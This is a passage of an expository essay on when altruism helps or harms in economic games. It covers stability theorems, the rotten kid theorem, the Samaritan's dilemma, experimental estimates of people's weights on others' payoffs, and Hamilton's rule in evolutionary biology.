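3. Multiply the first inequality by 1 − β and the second by 1 − α, and subtract the first from the second. The K terms cancel, leaving 2(β − α)W > 0, so W is positive.

A higher weight makes the shared gain, W, matter more and the advantage over the other player, K, matter less. If x loses to y at the lower weight and beats it at the higher one, W must be positive. For definitely unstable strategies, both comparisons are reversed, so W is negative. Stability concerns only nearby strategies, so Milchtaich's proof takes many tiny steps along the path.

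The theorem explains why altruism always helped the fishers when they had equal weights. A fisher takes less when a neighbour takes more, which makes the equilibrium stable. The theorem doesn't rule out the students' problem, because altruism in their game creates a new equilibrium instead of moving an old one. It also doesn't cover Ines and Omar, whose game is not symmetric.

### A public good with and without a tipping point

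In Milchtaich's clearest example, each member of a very large population contributes a share x of their endowment, between 0 and 1, to a public good. If the average contribution is y, everyone receives φ(y), so a contributor's material payoff is φ(y) − x. As on roads with very many drivers, altruists weigh the marginal effect, which here is φ′(y), the rate at which the public good grows with the average contribution.

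Milchtaich puts a weight r on this effect and 1 − r on the player's own payoff. A contribution between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium if

φ′(y) = 1/r − 1.

Since α = r/(1 − r), the condition is equivalent to φ′(y) = 1/α. The table shows the effect of raising r from 0.25 to 0.26 (α from 0.33 to 0.35) for two versions of φ.

| Public good | Contribution, r = 0.25 | Contribution, r = 0.26 | Payoff, r = 0.25 | Payoff, r = 0.26 |
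|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 4y − y² | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| φ = 2y + y² | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the first version, each contribution adds less than the one before. If people contribute a little more than the equilibrium amount, contributing becomes less worthwhile and they cut back, so the equilibrium is stable. In the second version, each contribution adds more than the one before, so people who contribute a little more than that amount want to contribute still more.

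The tipping point has again moved, falling from 0.50 to 0.42, which makes full contribution easier to reach. If people are contributing 0.50 when r rises to 0.26, they all want to contribute more, and they keep raising their contributions until everyone contributes everything and earns 2.

A similar pattern appears in Milchtaich's example of two firms that choose how much to produce. For a certain falling demand curve, there are two equilibria in which the firms produce equal amounts, a stable one with low output and an unstable one with high output. As the firms care more about each other's profits, output falls and profits rise at the stable equilibrium, but output rises and profits fall at the unstable one. The firms would therefore do better at the unstable equilibrium if they were slightly spiteful. Altruism can't reduce their profits if their total revenue is a concave function of total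 output, meaning that each extra unit adds less revenue than the one before.

### When players settle at the worse equilibrium

Milchtaich warns that the theorem uses a particular definition of stability, and that players can settle at equilibria that don't satisfy it. In the replicator dynamics, a model of evolution, options spread through a population when they earn more than the average and become less common when they earn less. Milchtaich gives an example based on rock, scissors, paper. The table shows the material payoff of the player who chooses the row.

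| | Against rock | Against scissors | Against paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| **Scissors** | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Paper** | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The only equilibrium among selfish players is a mixture of 34% rock, 28% scissors and 38% paper, with an average payoff of 0.069. With an altruism weight of 0.4, the mixture is 49% rock, 23% scissors and 28% paper, and the average payoff falls to 0.038. Scissors, which is part of both pairings with a positive total, becomes rarer. The replicator dynamics lead to the equilibrium at 0.4 from any starting mixture that includes all three options, so the harm doesn't depend on an unlikely equilibrium. This equilibrium is neither stable nor definitely unstable in Milchtaich's sense, so the theorem doesn't apply.

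Altruism can also change which equilibrium players reach without changing the equilibria themselves. *Stable Nash equilibria of medium access games under symmetric, socially altruistic behavior* (Kesidis, Jin and colleagues, 2010) studies two users of a radio channel. In each time slot, each user sends a message with some probability, and the message gets through only if the other user is silent. Users pay for each message that gets through, and at the going price the first user wants to succeed in 8/15 of the slots and the second in 1/15.

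Both users get exactly what they want when their sending probabilities are 2/3 and 1/5, or 4/5 and 1/3. Both pairs are equilibria for selfish users, and also for altruists, since neither user can improve the other's outcome.

Suppose the users gradually adjust towards their best replies. Kesidis and colleagues give a user's own payoff a weight of 1 if the user is selfish and 0 if the user cares only about the other, so α is the second user's share of the weight divided by the first's. Only the first pair is stable if α is below about 0.72, only the second if α is above about 1.38, and both are stable in between.

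The same number of messages gets through in either case, but the users in the second pair send about 31% more often and their messages collide twice as often. Altruism would therefore waste energy, but only among users who care about each other almost as much as about themselves, or more. This version of the model doesn't count energy use.

### The rotten kid theorem

In all the games so far, players choose at the same time. If they move in sequence, altruism can cause harm even when there is only one reasonable equilibrium, because the first player can take advantage of how the second will respond.

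In the 1970s, the economist Gary Becker drew an optimistic conclusion from the same fact. According to his rotten kid theorem, even selfish members of a family act in the family's interest if its head cares enough about them to give them money. *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism* (Povey, 2012) describes the family head as a link through which each member feels the effects of their actions on the others.

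Suppose a parent has wealth w and a child has s. Each one's payoff is the logarithm of what they spend, and the parent puts a weight α on the child's payoff. The parent chooses the gift t that maximises

ln(w − t) + α × ln(s + t).

At the best gift, one more unit is worth as much to the parent as it costs, so α/(s + t) = 1/(w − t). Solving for t gives

t = (αw − s)/(1 + α).

After the gift, the child has α(w + s)/(1 + α), a fixed share of the family's total wealth. With α = 0.5, the share is one third, so if the parent has 90 and the child has 30, the parent gives 10 and the child ends up with 40.

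Suppose the child could earn 12 more by doing something that costs the parent 30. The family's wealth would fall from 120 to 102 and the child would end up with 34, so a selfish child would refuse. The child would give up 6 to earn the parent 18, because that would raise the family's wealth to 132 and the child's share to 44.

The theorem has two limits. First, the parent must still want to give something after the child has acted. If the child gained 40 by making the parent lose 50, the child would have 70 and the parent 40. The parent would then give nothing, so the child would be much better off even though the family as a whole would lose 10.

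The second limit, which Theodore Bergstrom clarified in 1989, is that the child's actions must change only how much there is to share. If they also affect something the parent can't redistribute, such as the child's leisure, the child may act against the family's interest.

The formula also predicts that moving income from parent to child will not change what either of them spends, because the child's share depends only on the total. Povey cites studies of extended families in the United States and Japan, both of which rejected this prediction, so few families seem to work quite as Becker supposed.

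### The Samaritan's dilemma

The same gift can discourage the recipient from saving. Under the formula with α = 0.5, each extra unit the recipient has saved reduces the gift by two thirds of a unit, which acts like a two-thirds tax on saving. The economist James Buchanan called this kind of problem the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975.

Suppose a recipient has 60 today and nothing tomorrow, and a giver has 60 to spend tomorrow. The recipient decides how much to save, and the giver then decides how much to give. Payoffs are again logarithms of spending, and the recipient adds up the payoffs for the two days.

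| Giver's weight | Recipient saves | Gift | Recipient spends today | Recipient spends tomorrow | Giver spends | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 10.90 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 10.78 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 10.90 |
| Optimum | – | – | 40 | 40 | 40 | 11.07 |

If the giver is selfish, the recipient saves half. If the giver has an altruism weight of 0.5, the recipient spends everything today and relies on the gift, and welfare is lower than with a selfish giver. The same happens for any weight between 1/3 and 1. Below 1/3, the expected gift is so small that the recipient prefers to save. Even a fully altruistic giver does no better than a selfish one, because the recipient is still selfish.

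Both would prefer the recipient to save 20 and the giver still to give 20, rather than the outcome at 0.5. The recipient could then spend 40 on each day, and the giver would be no poorer. But a giver who sees savings of 20 gives only 6.67, so a recipient who foresees this doesn't save. They could do better only if the giver committed to a gift in advance or something compelled the recipient to save. With compulsory savings of 20, welfare would be 10.95, even though the giver would cut the gift to 6.67.

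Givers who anticipate the problem may make it worse. Povey describes a model by Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark (1988) in which the giver also decides how much to spend before the recipient does. The giver overspends early to leave less to give away later, which makes the recipient more careful. Both then divide their spending badly between the two periods, and a more altruistic giver can make the outcome less efficient.

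In *Altruism and Time Consistency* (1988), Assar Lindbeck and Jörgen Weibull showed that outcomes can be inefficient even if two people care equally about each other. As long as each values their own spending more than the other's, each has some reason to arrive at the second period poor.

The Samaritan's dilemma arises only if the giver can't credibly refuse to help. It doesn't require a tipping point or a failure to coordinate. In the example, a recipient who knows the giver's weight has a clear best choice.

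### Altruists who won't punish

When people meet repeatedly, selfish players can cooperate because each fears retaliation for a betrayal. Altruism reduces the temptation to betray, but it can also weaken the threat of retaliation. Bernheim and Stark observed that others may see an altruist as a "softy" whose threats they needn't take seriously.

Whether altruism helps depends on the game. Suppose two fishers each take a quarter of the resource every season and threaten to return to ordinary overfishing if either takes more. Selfish fishers keep to this if next season counts at least 53% as much to them as this one. If each gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.5, the figure falls to 50.5%, so altruism helps slightly.

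*Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment* (Povey, 2020) analyses a game in which more altruism can leave everyone worse off. People sit drinking beer in adjoining gardens on an island. One at a time, they finish their bottles and either walk to the bin or throw the bottle into a neighbour's garden. A thrown bottle lowers the neighbour's payoff by 1. Walking to the bin lowers the drinker's own payoff by a random amount between 0 and 1, so throwing always harms the neighbour more than it benefits the thrower.

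Anyone who throws a bottle becomes the target of everyone who finishes a drink afterwards. Anyone who refuses to punish when they should becomes the next target. Povey identifies three effects of altruism:

- Altruists have less to gain from throwing a bottle, because they count part of the neighbour's loss.
- They are less willing to throw bottles as a punishment.
- Punishment hurts them less, because they take some comfort in the walks that it saves the punishers.

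The table works out his conditions when all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely and each turn counts half as much as the one before.

| Weight | Greatest temptation to throw | Chance that a punisher throws | Expected punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 11% | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The island can stay free of litter if the expected punishment is at least as great as the temptation. This holds for weights from 0 to 0.6 and at exactly 1. Between 0.6 and 1, the expected punishment disappears faster than the temptation does. Povey proves that the island can never stay litter-free at weights slightly below 1, however patient people are. In this example, people need the least patience when the weight is about 0.42.

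The damage near full altruism is small, though. People who never punish throw a bottle only if the walk would cost them more than α, so on average each turn wastes (1 − α)²/2. That is 0.08 at a weight of 0.6 and 0.005 at 0.9, compared with 0.5 among selfish people who never punish. The result also compares the best equilibria. Selfish people can keep the island litter-free only if everyone sees who threw a bottle and agrees on whom to punish. Otherwise, they all throw their bottles every time.

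Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, reach a similar conclusion without repeated play. In their model, people contribute to a common project, see what everyone gave, and can then pay to harm one another. They punish because low contributions make them angry, and altruism reduces that anger.

Suppose five people each choose a contribution e between 0 and 1. Each unit contributed raises everyone's payoff by 0.3, and contributing e lowers the contributor's own payoff by e²/2. Each person puts a fixed weight α on every other person's payoff, plus up to 0.075 more if that person contributes fully and up to 0.075 less if that person contributes nothing. People punish someone when their total weight on that person's payoff is negative.

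When α = 0, people contribute 0.5, just enough to avoid punishment. As α rises, the others tolerate lower contributions, so people give less. At α = 0.03, people contribute 0.3, as selfish people would if nobody could punish, and each person's material payoff has fallen from 0.625 to 0.405. Above that level, contributions rise again because people care about the benefit to others, but they don't return to 0.5 until α reaches about 0.17. Hwang and Bowles prove that altruism does harm over a wider range of α when people react more strongly to others' contributions.

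There is also laboratory evidence that altruists punish less. Among American students, those who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent, on average, 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment. In Russia, adults who contributed more to a common project punished low contributors less. These studies support the assumption that altruism reduces punishment, but they didn't test whether contributions fall as a result.

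## What weights people show, and what they believe about others

Whether altruism helps or harms in these games depends on how large people's weights are. We can't observe a weight directly, but we can put a limit on it by seeing how a person trades their own money against someone else's. A person who gives up $1 so that a stranger gains $3 has a weight of at least 1/3, and one who declines has a weight of at most 1/3. Choices at other exchange rates narrow the range.

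### Giving at different prices

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, put such choices to 176 students from economics courses, using a variant of the dictator game. In each decision, a student split 40 to 100 tokens with an anonymous other student, and a token could be worth more to one of them than to the other. Giving the other student a point cost a third of a point when a token was worth 1 point to its holder and 3 to the other student, and 3 points when those values were reversed. Most students made eight decisions at prices from 1/3 to 3, and 34 of them made eleven at prices from 1/4 to 4. A point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters paid out one randomly chosen decision.

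On average, students passed on 37% of their tokens at a price of 1/4, 23% at a price of 1 and 9% at a price of 4. Only 18 of the 176 students ever contradicted themselves, for example by preferring A to B in one decision and B to A in another, and only three did so by more than a small margin. By comparison, 78% of simulated students who chose at random contradicted themselves within eight decisions.

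About 43% of the students followed one of three simple rules exactly. Andreoni and Miller sorted the others by the rule that came closest to their choices.

| Rule | Followed exactly | Exactly or approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 23% | 47% |
| Make the two payoffs equal | 14% | 30% |
| Give each token to whoever gets more points for it | 6% | 22% |

Students who kept everything have a weight below the lowest price they faced, which was 1/3 for most of them. The 11 students who always gave tokens to whoever got more for them have weights between 1/2 and 2. Six of these kept everything at a price of 1, so their weights are between 1/2 and 1.

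No fixed weight on the other player's payoff describes the students who equalised payoffs. With 40 tokens, they passed on 30 when giving the other player one unit of payoff meant losing three of their own, but only 10 when it meant losing a third of a unit. A player with a fixed weight never passes on more tokens when giving means a larger loss.

### A scale for social value orientation

Psychologists usually measure weights with the social value orientation angle. The most common test today is the set of six sliders that Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf introduced in *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (2011). One slider runs from 85 for each person to 100 for oneself and 50 for the other. Compared with the unequal end, the equal end costs the chooser 15 and gives the other person 35 more, so someone with a fixed weight α chooses it if α is above 3/7.

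A researcher calculates the angle by averaging the six amounts a participant allocates to themselves and the six they allocate to the other person, then subtracting 50 from each average. The angle's tangent is the other person's result divided by the participant's. The next table shows the four classes, the fixed weights that lead to each, and the share of people in each. The first sample is students at a European university who took the test twice. The Polish and Swedish samples, of about 150 people each, come from *Future of nature, our future*.

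| Class | Angle | Fixed weight | Students | Poland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Above 57.15° | Above 2.33 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | 0.41 to 2.33 | 58–64% | 77% | 83% |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | −0.43 to 0.41 | 34–39% | 22% | 14% |
| Competitive | Below −12.04° | Below −0.43 | 2–3% | 0% | 1% |

The class names are misleading for anyone who thinks in terms of α. A person with a weight of 0.3 is an altruist in a game but counts as individualistic here. The altruistic class includes only people who value a stranger's money more than twice as much as their own.

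The angle also only roughly indicates a person's exact weight. Anyone with a fixed weight between 0 and 0.41 makes the same six choices and scores 7.8°. Someone who always equalises payoffs scores 37.5°, and someone who maximises the total scores almost the same, at least 37.1°. Murphy and colleagues added nine optional sliders to tell these two motives apart.

*Wherefore art thou competitors* describes an older test that asks people to choose among three options nine times. In one example, the options are 480 for each person, 540 for oneself and 280 for the other, or 480 for oneself and 80 for the other. Someone who chooses the first option over the second gives up 60 so that the other person gets 200 more, which requires a weight of at least 0.3 on the other's payoff. The test classifies people by the kind of option they choose at least six times and leaves the rest unclassified.

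### Does a person's weight last?

Of 46 students who repeated the sliders after a week, 41 (89%) stayed in the same class, and their two angles had a correlation of 0.92 (the maximum is 1). Only 70% of people stayed in the same class on the older test.

*Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* (De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra, 2022) followed 495 people from a representative Dutch panel for six months. Correlations between any two of the monthly tests ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. Scores, measured as angles, clustered around 8° and 35°, close to the scores for selfishness and for equal sharing. In *Social value orientation modulates fairness processing during social decision-making*, 51 people repeated the test after a year, and the correlation was 0.89.

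However, the Dutch participants were dividing imaginary money. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues cite another experiment in which the correlation after a week was 0.75 without real payments but 0.35 with them. Murphy and colleagues used real money and found a correlation of 0.92. Because the two paid results differ and both samples were small, it is still unclear how stable people's choices are when giving costs them money.

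A stable weight is useful only if it predicts what people do in games. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* cites a 2021 study by Hedegaard, Kerschbamer, Müller and Tyran, which found that people's concerns for others are stable across games as well as over time. But when Murphy and colleagues had 100 people take the slider test and then play a prisoners' dilemma once, the correlation between angle and cooperation was only 0.24.

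### Weights fitted to contributions

Researchers can also estimate weights from play in a game. In *Private costs and public benefits*, Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) gave 32 students 25 tokens each in ten versions of the common pot. A student earned 5 cents for each token they kept. Each token they contributed earned them 2 or 4 cents and earned every other member of their group between 2 and 12 cents. Groups had two or four people. The students made all ten decisions without learning what anyone else had done, so they couldn't return favours.

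Grouping the ten versions by the weight needed to contribute shows that students gave more when they needed less altruism to do so.

| Weight needed to contribute | Average contribution in each version (out of 25 tokens) |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4.9, 6.7, 7.7 |
| 1/4 | 12.4 |
| 1/6 | 10.5, 10.7, 11.7 |
| 1/12 | 10.6, 14.5 |
| 1/18 | 14.3 |

A single fixed weight would produce contributions of 0 or 25, so Goeree and colleagues assumed that people also make mistakes, and are less likely to make a mistake the more it lowers their weighted payoff. In their model, the probability of each contribution is proportional to exp(weighted payoff/μ), where μ measures how erratic the choices are. The best-fitting weight was 0.10, so a typical student would pay up to 10 cents to give someone else a dollar.

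The weights estimated for individual students ranged from −0.5 to 0.45. Three students never contributed anything, 23 had positive weights, and six had negative weights, only one of which was clearly different from zero.

Students also cared how many people shared the benefit. When a token brought others a total of 12 cents, students contributed 14.5 tokens if one person received it all and 10.6 if three people shared it. A weight on the sum of the others' payoffs can't produce this difference.

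### Gifts between nothing and everything

In an ordinary dictator game, where giving a dollar costs a dollar, a player who puts a fixed weight below 1 on the other player's payoff gives nothing. Actual gifts averaged about 23% of the sum in Andreoni and Miller's experiment and in the earlier one on which they modelled it. Gifts averaged 9% and 15% in two studies with a stricter "double-blind" procedure to protect anonymity, so part of the giving may depend on who is watching.

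One fix is to let the weight fall as the other person gets richer. CORE Econ gives the example of Zoë, who wins £200 and can share it with her flatmate. If they each had £120, she would give up only £4 for her flatmate to get £10 more, a weight of 0.4. Her weight is higher when she has more than her flatmate. She gives away £60 and stops, because by then the weight has fallen to 1.

Andreoni and Miller fitted a curve of this type to the students who followed none of the three rules exactly. In their formula, the weight on the other's payoff is c × (own payoff/other's payoff)^k, where c is the weight when the two payoffs are equal and k sets how quickly the weight changes with their ratio. The table follows from their estimates.

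| Students closest to | Weight at equal payoffs | Weight with twice as much as the other | Gift out of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping everything | 0.32 | 0.42 | $0.47 |
| Equalising payoffs | 0.53 | 1.35 | $3.84 |
| Maximising the total | 0.74 | 0.93 | $2.83 |

Another fix is to add "warm glow", a bonus for the act of giving. A constant bonus per dollar would still lead to all-or-nothing gifts, so the bonus for each extra dollar has to shrink as the gift grows. For example, a player with α = 0.1 and a bonus of 1.8 × ln(gift) gives $2, because at that point giving costs 90 cents per dollar, after counting the recipient's gain, and adds 90 cents of glow per dollar.

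In Goeree and colleagues' experiment, people gave more when a gift did more good, which warm glow alone would not explain. A model with only warm glow also fitted worse than one with only a weight on others' payoffs. When the model included both, the estimated warm-glow bonus was not clearly different from zero.

Other experiments, however, led Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996) to conclude in *Altruism, Reputation, and Noise in Linear Public Goods Experiments* that people are neither altruistic nor spiteful on average. A year later, they reported evidence for warm glow from an experiment in which each of four people could keep a token or put it in a pot, which then paid everyone either 3 or 15 units.

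Levine (1998) reanalysed these data in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*. When contributing cost people 5 units after counting their own return, nobody contributed if the pot paid 3, but 60% did if it paid 15. Levine argues that the original analysis missed this because it assumed everybody had the same weight, which averaged the altruists with the many people who didn't respond to others' gains.

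### Refused offers

In the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses an offer of s out of $10 gives up s and costs the proposer 10 − s. A responder with a fixed weight refuses only if

α < −s/(10 − s).

A player refuses an offer of $2 only if their weight is below −1/4, and nobody with a positive weight refuses any offer. Levine used the 130 offers from the final round of experiments that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries. The offers in the table are rounded, and the lowest group includes all offers of $3.25 or less.

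| Offer | Share of offers | Accepted | Weight needed to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 28% | 100% | Below −1 |
| $4 | 52% | 82% | Below −2/3 |
| $3 | 20% | 65% | Below −3/7 |

These refusals are hard to reconcile with people's gifts. Spiteful students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment would have kept all their tokens, so at most 23% of them can have been spiteful. Yet 35% of responders refused the lowest offers. If the two groups were alike, some people who give money to strangers must also be willing to lose money themselves to make a stranger lose some.

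Inequality aversion allows for this, because the weight a player puts on others' payoffs is positive when the player is ahead and negative when behind. But its linear form predicts that dictators give either nothing or half, so it doesn't explain gifts of a fifth. When Goeree and colleagues fitted the model to the contributions in their experiment, they estimated an "envy" parameter of −0.22, the opposite sign from the one the model assumes. Their students were happy for others to earn more even when behind, perhaps because nobody had treated them badly.

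### Weights that depend on the other person's

In Levine's model, people care more about those who are themselves altruistic. Each player i has a disposition a_i between −1 and 1, and the weight of player i on player j is

w_ij = (a_i + λ × a_j)/(1 + λ),

where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, this is an ordinary fixed weight. Dispositions are private, so players have to infer them from behaviour, and a greedy demand lowers the weight that the responder puts on the proposer.

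Levine first showed that λ = 0 can't explain the ultimatum data. He assumed that altruistic, normal and spiteful types offer $5, $4 and $3. Spiteful players refuse $4, so about 71% of normal players must accept $3 for the overall acceptance rate to be 65%. Because some normal players accept $3 and others refuse it, they must be indifferent between the two, which requires a weight of −3/7 on the proposer's payoff.

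But a proposer with that weight would do better by offering $3 than $4. Keeping $7 is worth 7 − 3/7 × 3 = 5.71, and the offer is accepted 65% of the time, for an average of 3.71. Keeping $6 averages 3.43. With λ above 0, the normal type can be milder towards most people and still refuse an offer from someone who looks spiteful.

The parameters Levine settled on are λ = 0.45 and three dispositions: −0.9 for 20% of people, −0.22 for 52% and 0.29 for 28%. They give these weights:

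| | Towards a spiteful person | Towards a normal person | Towards an altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spiteful type (20%)** | −0.90 | −0.69 | −0.53 |
| **Normal type (52%)** | −0.43 | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| **Altruistic type (28%)** | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The altruists' weight of 0.29 comes from another game, in which two players take turns. On each turn, a player either grabs 80% of a pot, leaving 20% for the other player, or passes, which doubles the pot. Selfish players would grab at once, but only 8% did. At the last move, the second player could grab $3.20 and leave $0.80, or pass and get $1.60 while the other got $6.40. About 18% passed, giving up $1.60 to give the other player $5.60 more, which needs a weight of at least 2/7, or 0.29.

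With all the parameters fixed, Levine checked the earlier moves. If players had his estimated weights, their choices cost them about 1.5 cents per game compared with the best they could have done. If they were selfish, the cost was 14.5 cents.

The model also fits average contributions to a common pot well. In games where the altruistic type's weight on others' payoffs was high enough to make contributing worthwhile, people gave 24% to 29% of their tokens on average, close to the 28% of people the model treats as altruists.

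The model even explains why people with such varied weights can look selfish in a market. In one experiment, nine buyers bid for an item worth $10 to each, and the price soon rose to $9.95 or $10. If one buyer bids less, another gets the item, and that buyer and the seller gain $10 between them whatever the price. So neither altruism nor spite changes which bid is best.

The model fails in the dictator game because every weight is below 1. Its large share of spiteful people is another weakness. Levine himself notes that people showed very little spite in a four-player game played only once, where they had no earlier bad treatment to retaliate against.

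Andreoni and Miller's experiment included a similar test. The 34 students in the last session held a fixed number of tokens and chose how much every token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. In one case they had 10 tokens and the other student had 130, so each cent they took off the value lost them 10 cents and the other student 130. Levine's normal type, with a weight of −0.22 on an average stranger, would lower the value to zero, and so would the spiteful type, so his model predicts that 72% would choose zero. Seven students lowered the value, and only one chose zero. Refusing an insulting offer therefore seems to be mostly a reaction to the proposer's conduct, not a standing wish to harm strangers.

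### When the other player's weight is hidden

Levine's players judge each other from their moves. In a prisoners' dilemma that two strangers play once, there are no earlier moves, so each player has to rely on a belief. Suppose a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability q. The costs and gains in the two earlier thresholds then become averages over the other's two possible choices, so the player cooperates if

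α ≥ (q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S))/(q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)).

With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, where fear is greater than greed, this becomes α ≥ (2 − q)/(3 + q). A player with α = 0.5 then cooperates if q is at least 1/3, as in the earlier example. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where greed is greater than fear, the same player cooperates only if q is at most 2/3.

In *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), the economist Yosuke Hashidate studies players who know how weights are spread in the population but don't know their partner's weight. In equilibrium, the share of players who cooperate must equal the probability of cooperation that they all expect.

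Suppose weights are spread evenly between 1/4 and 2/3, the two thresholds in both games. When greed is greater, the share of people expected to cooperate matches the share who do only at about 54%. When fear is greater, the two match at both 0% and 100%. If people expect nobody to cooperate, the weight needed is 2/3, and nobody has more than that. If they expect everybody to cooperate, the weight needed is 1/4, and everyone has at least that. Hashidate concludes that the same people, with the same weights and the same correct knowledge of the population, can end up with either outcome.

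The bad equilibrium is fragile in this example, though. If people expect 10% to cooperate, about 13% do. If they then expect 13%, about 17% do, and so on until everyone cooperates. Whether there are two equilibria also depends on how the weights are spread. If the weights range evenly from 0 to 1, the only equilibrium has about 62% cooperating.

Hashidate suggests that groups in the same experiment may differ because of their expectations, not their weights, in which case some groups would cluster at high cooperation and others at low. The experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini can't settle this, because greed was greater than fear in three of its four versions and equal to it in the fourth, which had the most cooperation.

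### Doubting one's own beliefs

People may also mistrust their own estimate of others. A player with α = 0.5 in the game with payoffs 5, 4, 2 and 0 might think the other will cooperate with probability 1/2, but cautiously act as if it were 0.3. That is below the threshold of 1/3 for cooperating, so the player defects, although cooperating would be better if the original estimate were right.

Hashidate models this by having the player consider the worst plausible belief, with a penalty for straying from the best guess. The larger the penalty, θ, the more the player trusts that guess. In an example with payoffs of 10, 5, 1 and 0, the player's best guess is a 64% chance that the partner's weight is above a benchmark of 0.43. The player acts as if that chance were 57% at θ = 20, 36% at θ = 5, and 1% at θ = 1. Hashidate takes 50% as the minimum for cooperation, which requires a θ of about 10.3.

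Hashidate acknowledges that this step is an approximation. It compares the partner's weight with a fixed benchmark instead of considering how likely the partner is to cooperate. In his example, this reverses the effect of doubt about the partner. Greed is greater than fear, so by the formula above, a player who expects the partner to cooperate half the time needs a weight of 0.43 to cooperate, while one who expects certain defection needs only 0.11. Doubt should therefore make such a player more willing to cooperate. The conclusion that doubt destroys cooperation holds only when fear is greater than greed.

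Hashidate proposes testing this idea in those games by measuring people's social value orientation, what they expect of their partner and how confident they are in that expectation. Among people with the same orientation and expectation, the more confident should cooperate more often.

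## Which weights evolution favours

The weights people put on others' payoffs in experiments range from clearly negative to well above zero. To explain that spread, researchers ask which weights would become more common if people inherited them from their parents or copied them from successful neighbours. Whether a weight spreads then depends on the material payoffs of the people who have it. An altruist may be content with a low material payoff, but if payoffs are measured in offspring, there will be fewer altruists in the next generation.

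### Hamilton's rule

In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene that makes animals help their relatives will spread. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, states the condition as

r × b > c.

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely than chance the recipient is to carry the same gene. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings.

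The rule is easiest to see for a rare gene whose carriers always help their siblings. Each carrier has c fewer offspring because it helps. With probability r, its sibling is also a carrier and helps in return, which gives it b more offspring. On average, carriers therefore have r × b − c more offspring than other animals. If helping means 1 fewer offspring for the helper and 3 more for the sibling, the gene spreads among full siblings, where r × b is 1.5, but not among half-siblings, where r × b is 0.75 and so less than 1.

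Biologists often express the same idea as inclusive fitness, which Milchtaich describes as an animal's own fitness plus r times the fitness of each relative its actions affect. This is a weighted payoff with α = r, so Hamilton's rule is the same as the donation-game threshold, and full siblings behave like players with a weight of 1/2. In a small population, relatedness can be negative when two animals are less genetically similar than average, and one can then raise its inclusive fitness by harming the other.

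Biologists use "altruism" to describe a behaviour's effects on the fitness of the actor and others, while economists use it to describe a motive (Alger et al., 2020), so a bacterium can be an altruist only in the biologists' sense.

### When costs and benefits don't add up

*The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* notes that Hamilton assumed costs and benefits are additive, so that the cost of helping is the same whether or not the relative helps too. In most games, that cost depends on what the relative does. The biologist John Maynard Smith proposed treating relatives in such games as players who maximise their own payoff plus r times the relative's. In 1979, Alan Grafen showed that this can give the wrong answer.

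Suppose half-siblings play a prisoners' dilemma with T = 7, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1. Facing a defector, a player with α = 1/4 gets a weighted payoff of 1 + 7/4 = 2.75 from cooperating and 2 + 2/4 = 2.5 from defecting, so it cooperates. But a rare gene that makes its carriers cooperate dies out in a population of defectors. A carrier's half-sibling also cooperates with probability 1/4, so carriers average 4/4 + 3/4 = 1.75 offspring, while defectors average 2.

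The weighted payoff credits the cooperator with raising the sibling's payoff to 7. But a sibling who carries the gene cooperates as well and gets only 4. Grafen's formula avoids the mistake by averaging over the two kinds of partner a rare carrier meets:

r × (payoff if both make this choice) + (1 − r) × (payoff against the usual choice).

Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, defend inclusive fitness against this kind of example. They object that Hamilton counted only the part of the relative's payoff that the actor causes. They are right about the definition, but this doesn't resolve the half-sibling example, because subtracting an amount that the actor can't change doesn't change the actor's best choice.

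The second argument relies on the fact that animals can usually vary how often they do something. Consider a gene that makes its carriers cooperate 1% of the time. Two carriers almost never cooperate on the same occasion, so the costs and benefits are again nearly additive. The carrier loses 1 unit in 1% of cases, and a quarter of the time it has a sibling who brings it 5 units in 1% of cases. On average it gains 1.25 units for every 1 unit lost, so the gene spreads. Genes for slightly more cooperation keep spreading until animals cooperate 10% of the time, which is also the mixed equilibrium for two players with α = 1/4.

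Van Veelen's solution is to add a term to the rule for each way in which the effects interact. In this game, cooperating costs a player 1, a cooperating sibling brings 5, and if both cooperate each gets 2 less than those figures imply. If a share p of the population carries a gene for always cooperating, the gene spreads when

5r − 2(r + (1 − r)p) > 1.

Among full siblings this holds as long as p is below 1/2, so the population ends up half cooperators and half defectors.

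One can also keep the old rule and refit b and c in each generation, which always predicts the direction of selection correctly. For full siblings, however, the fitted benefit would fall from 4.33 to 3.67 and the fitted cost would rise from 1.67 to 2.33 as the gene went from rare to universal, even though the game stayed the same. Van Veelen takes such changes as a sign that the rule leaves something out. Some biologists have said that Hamilton's rule almost never holds and others that it is as general as natural selection, and Van Veelen's position seems better than either.

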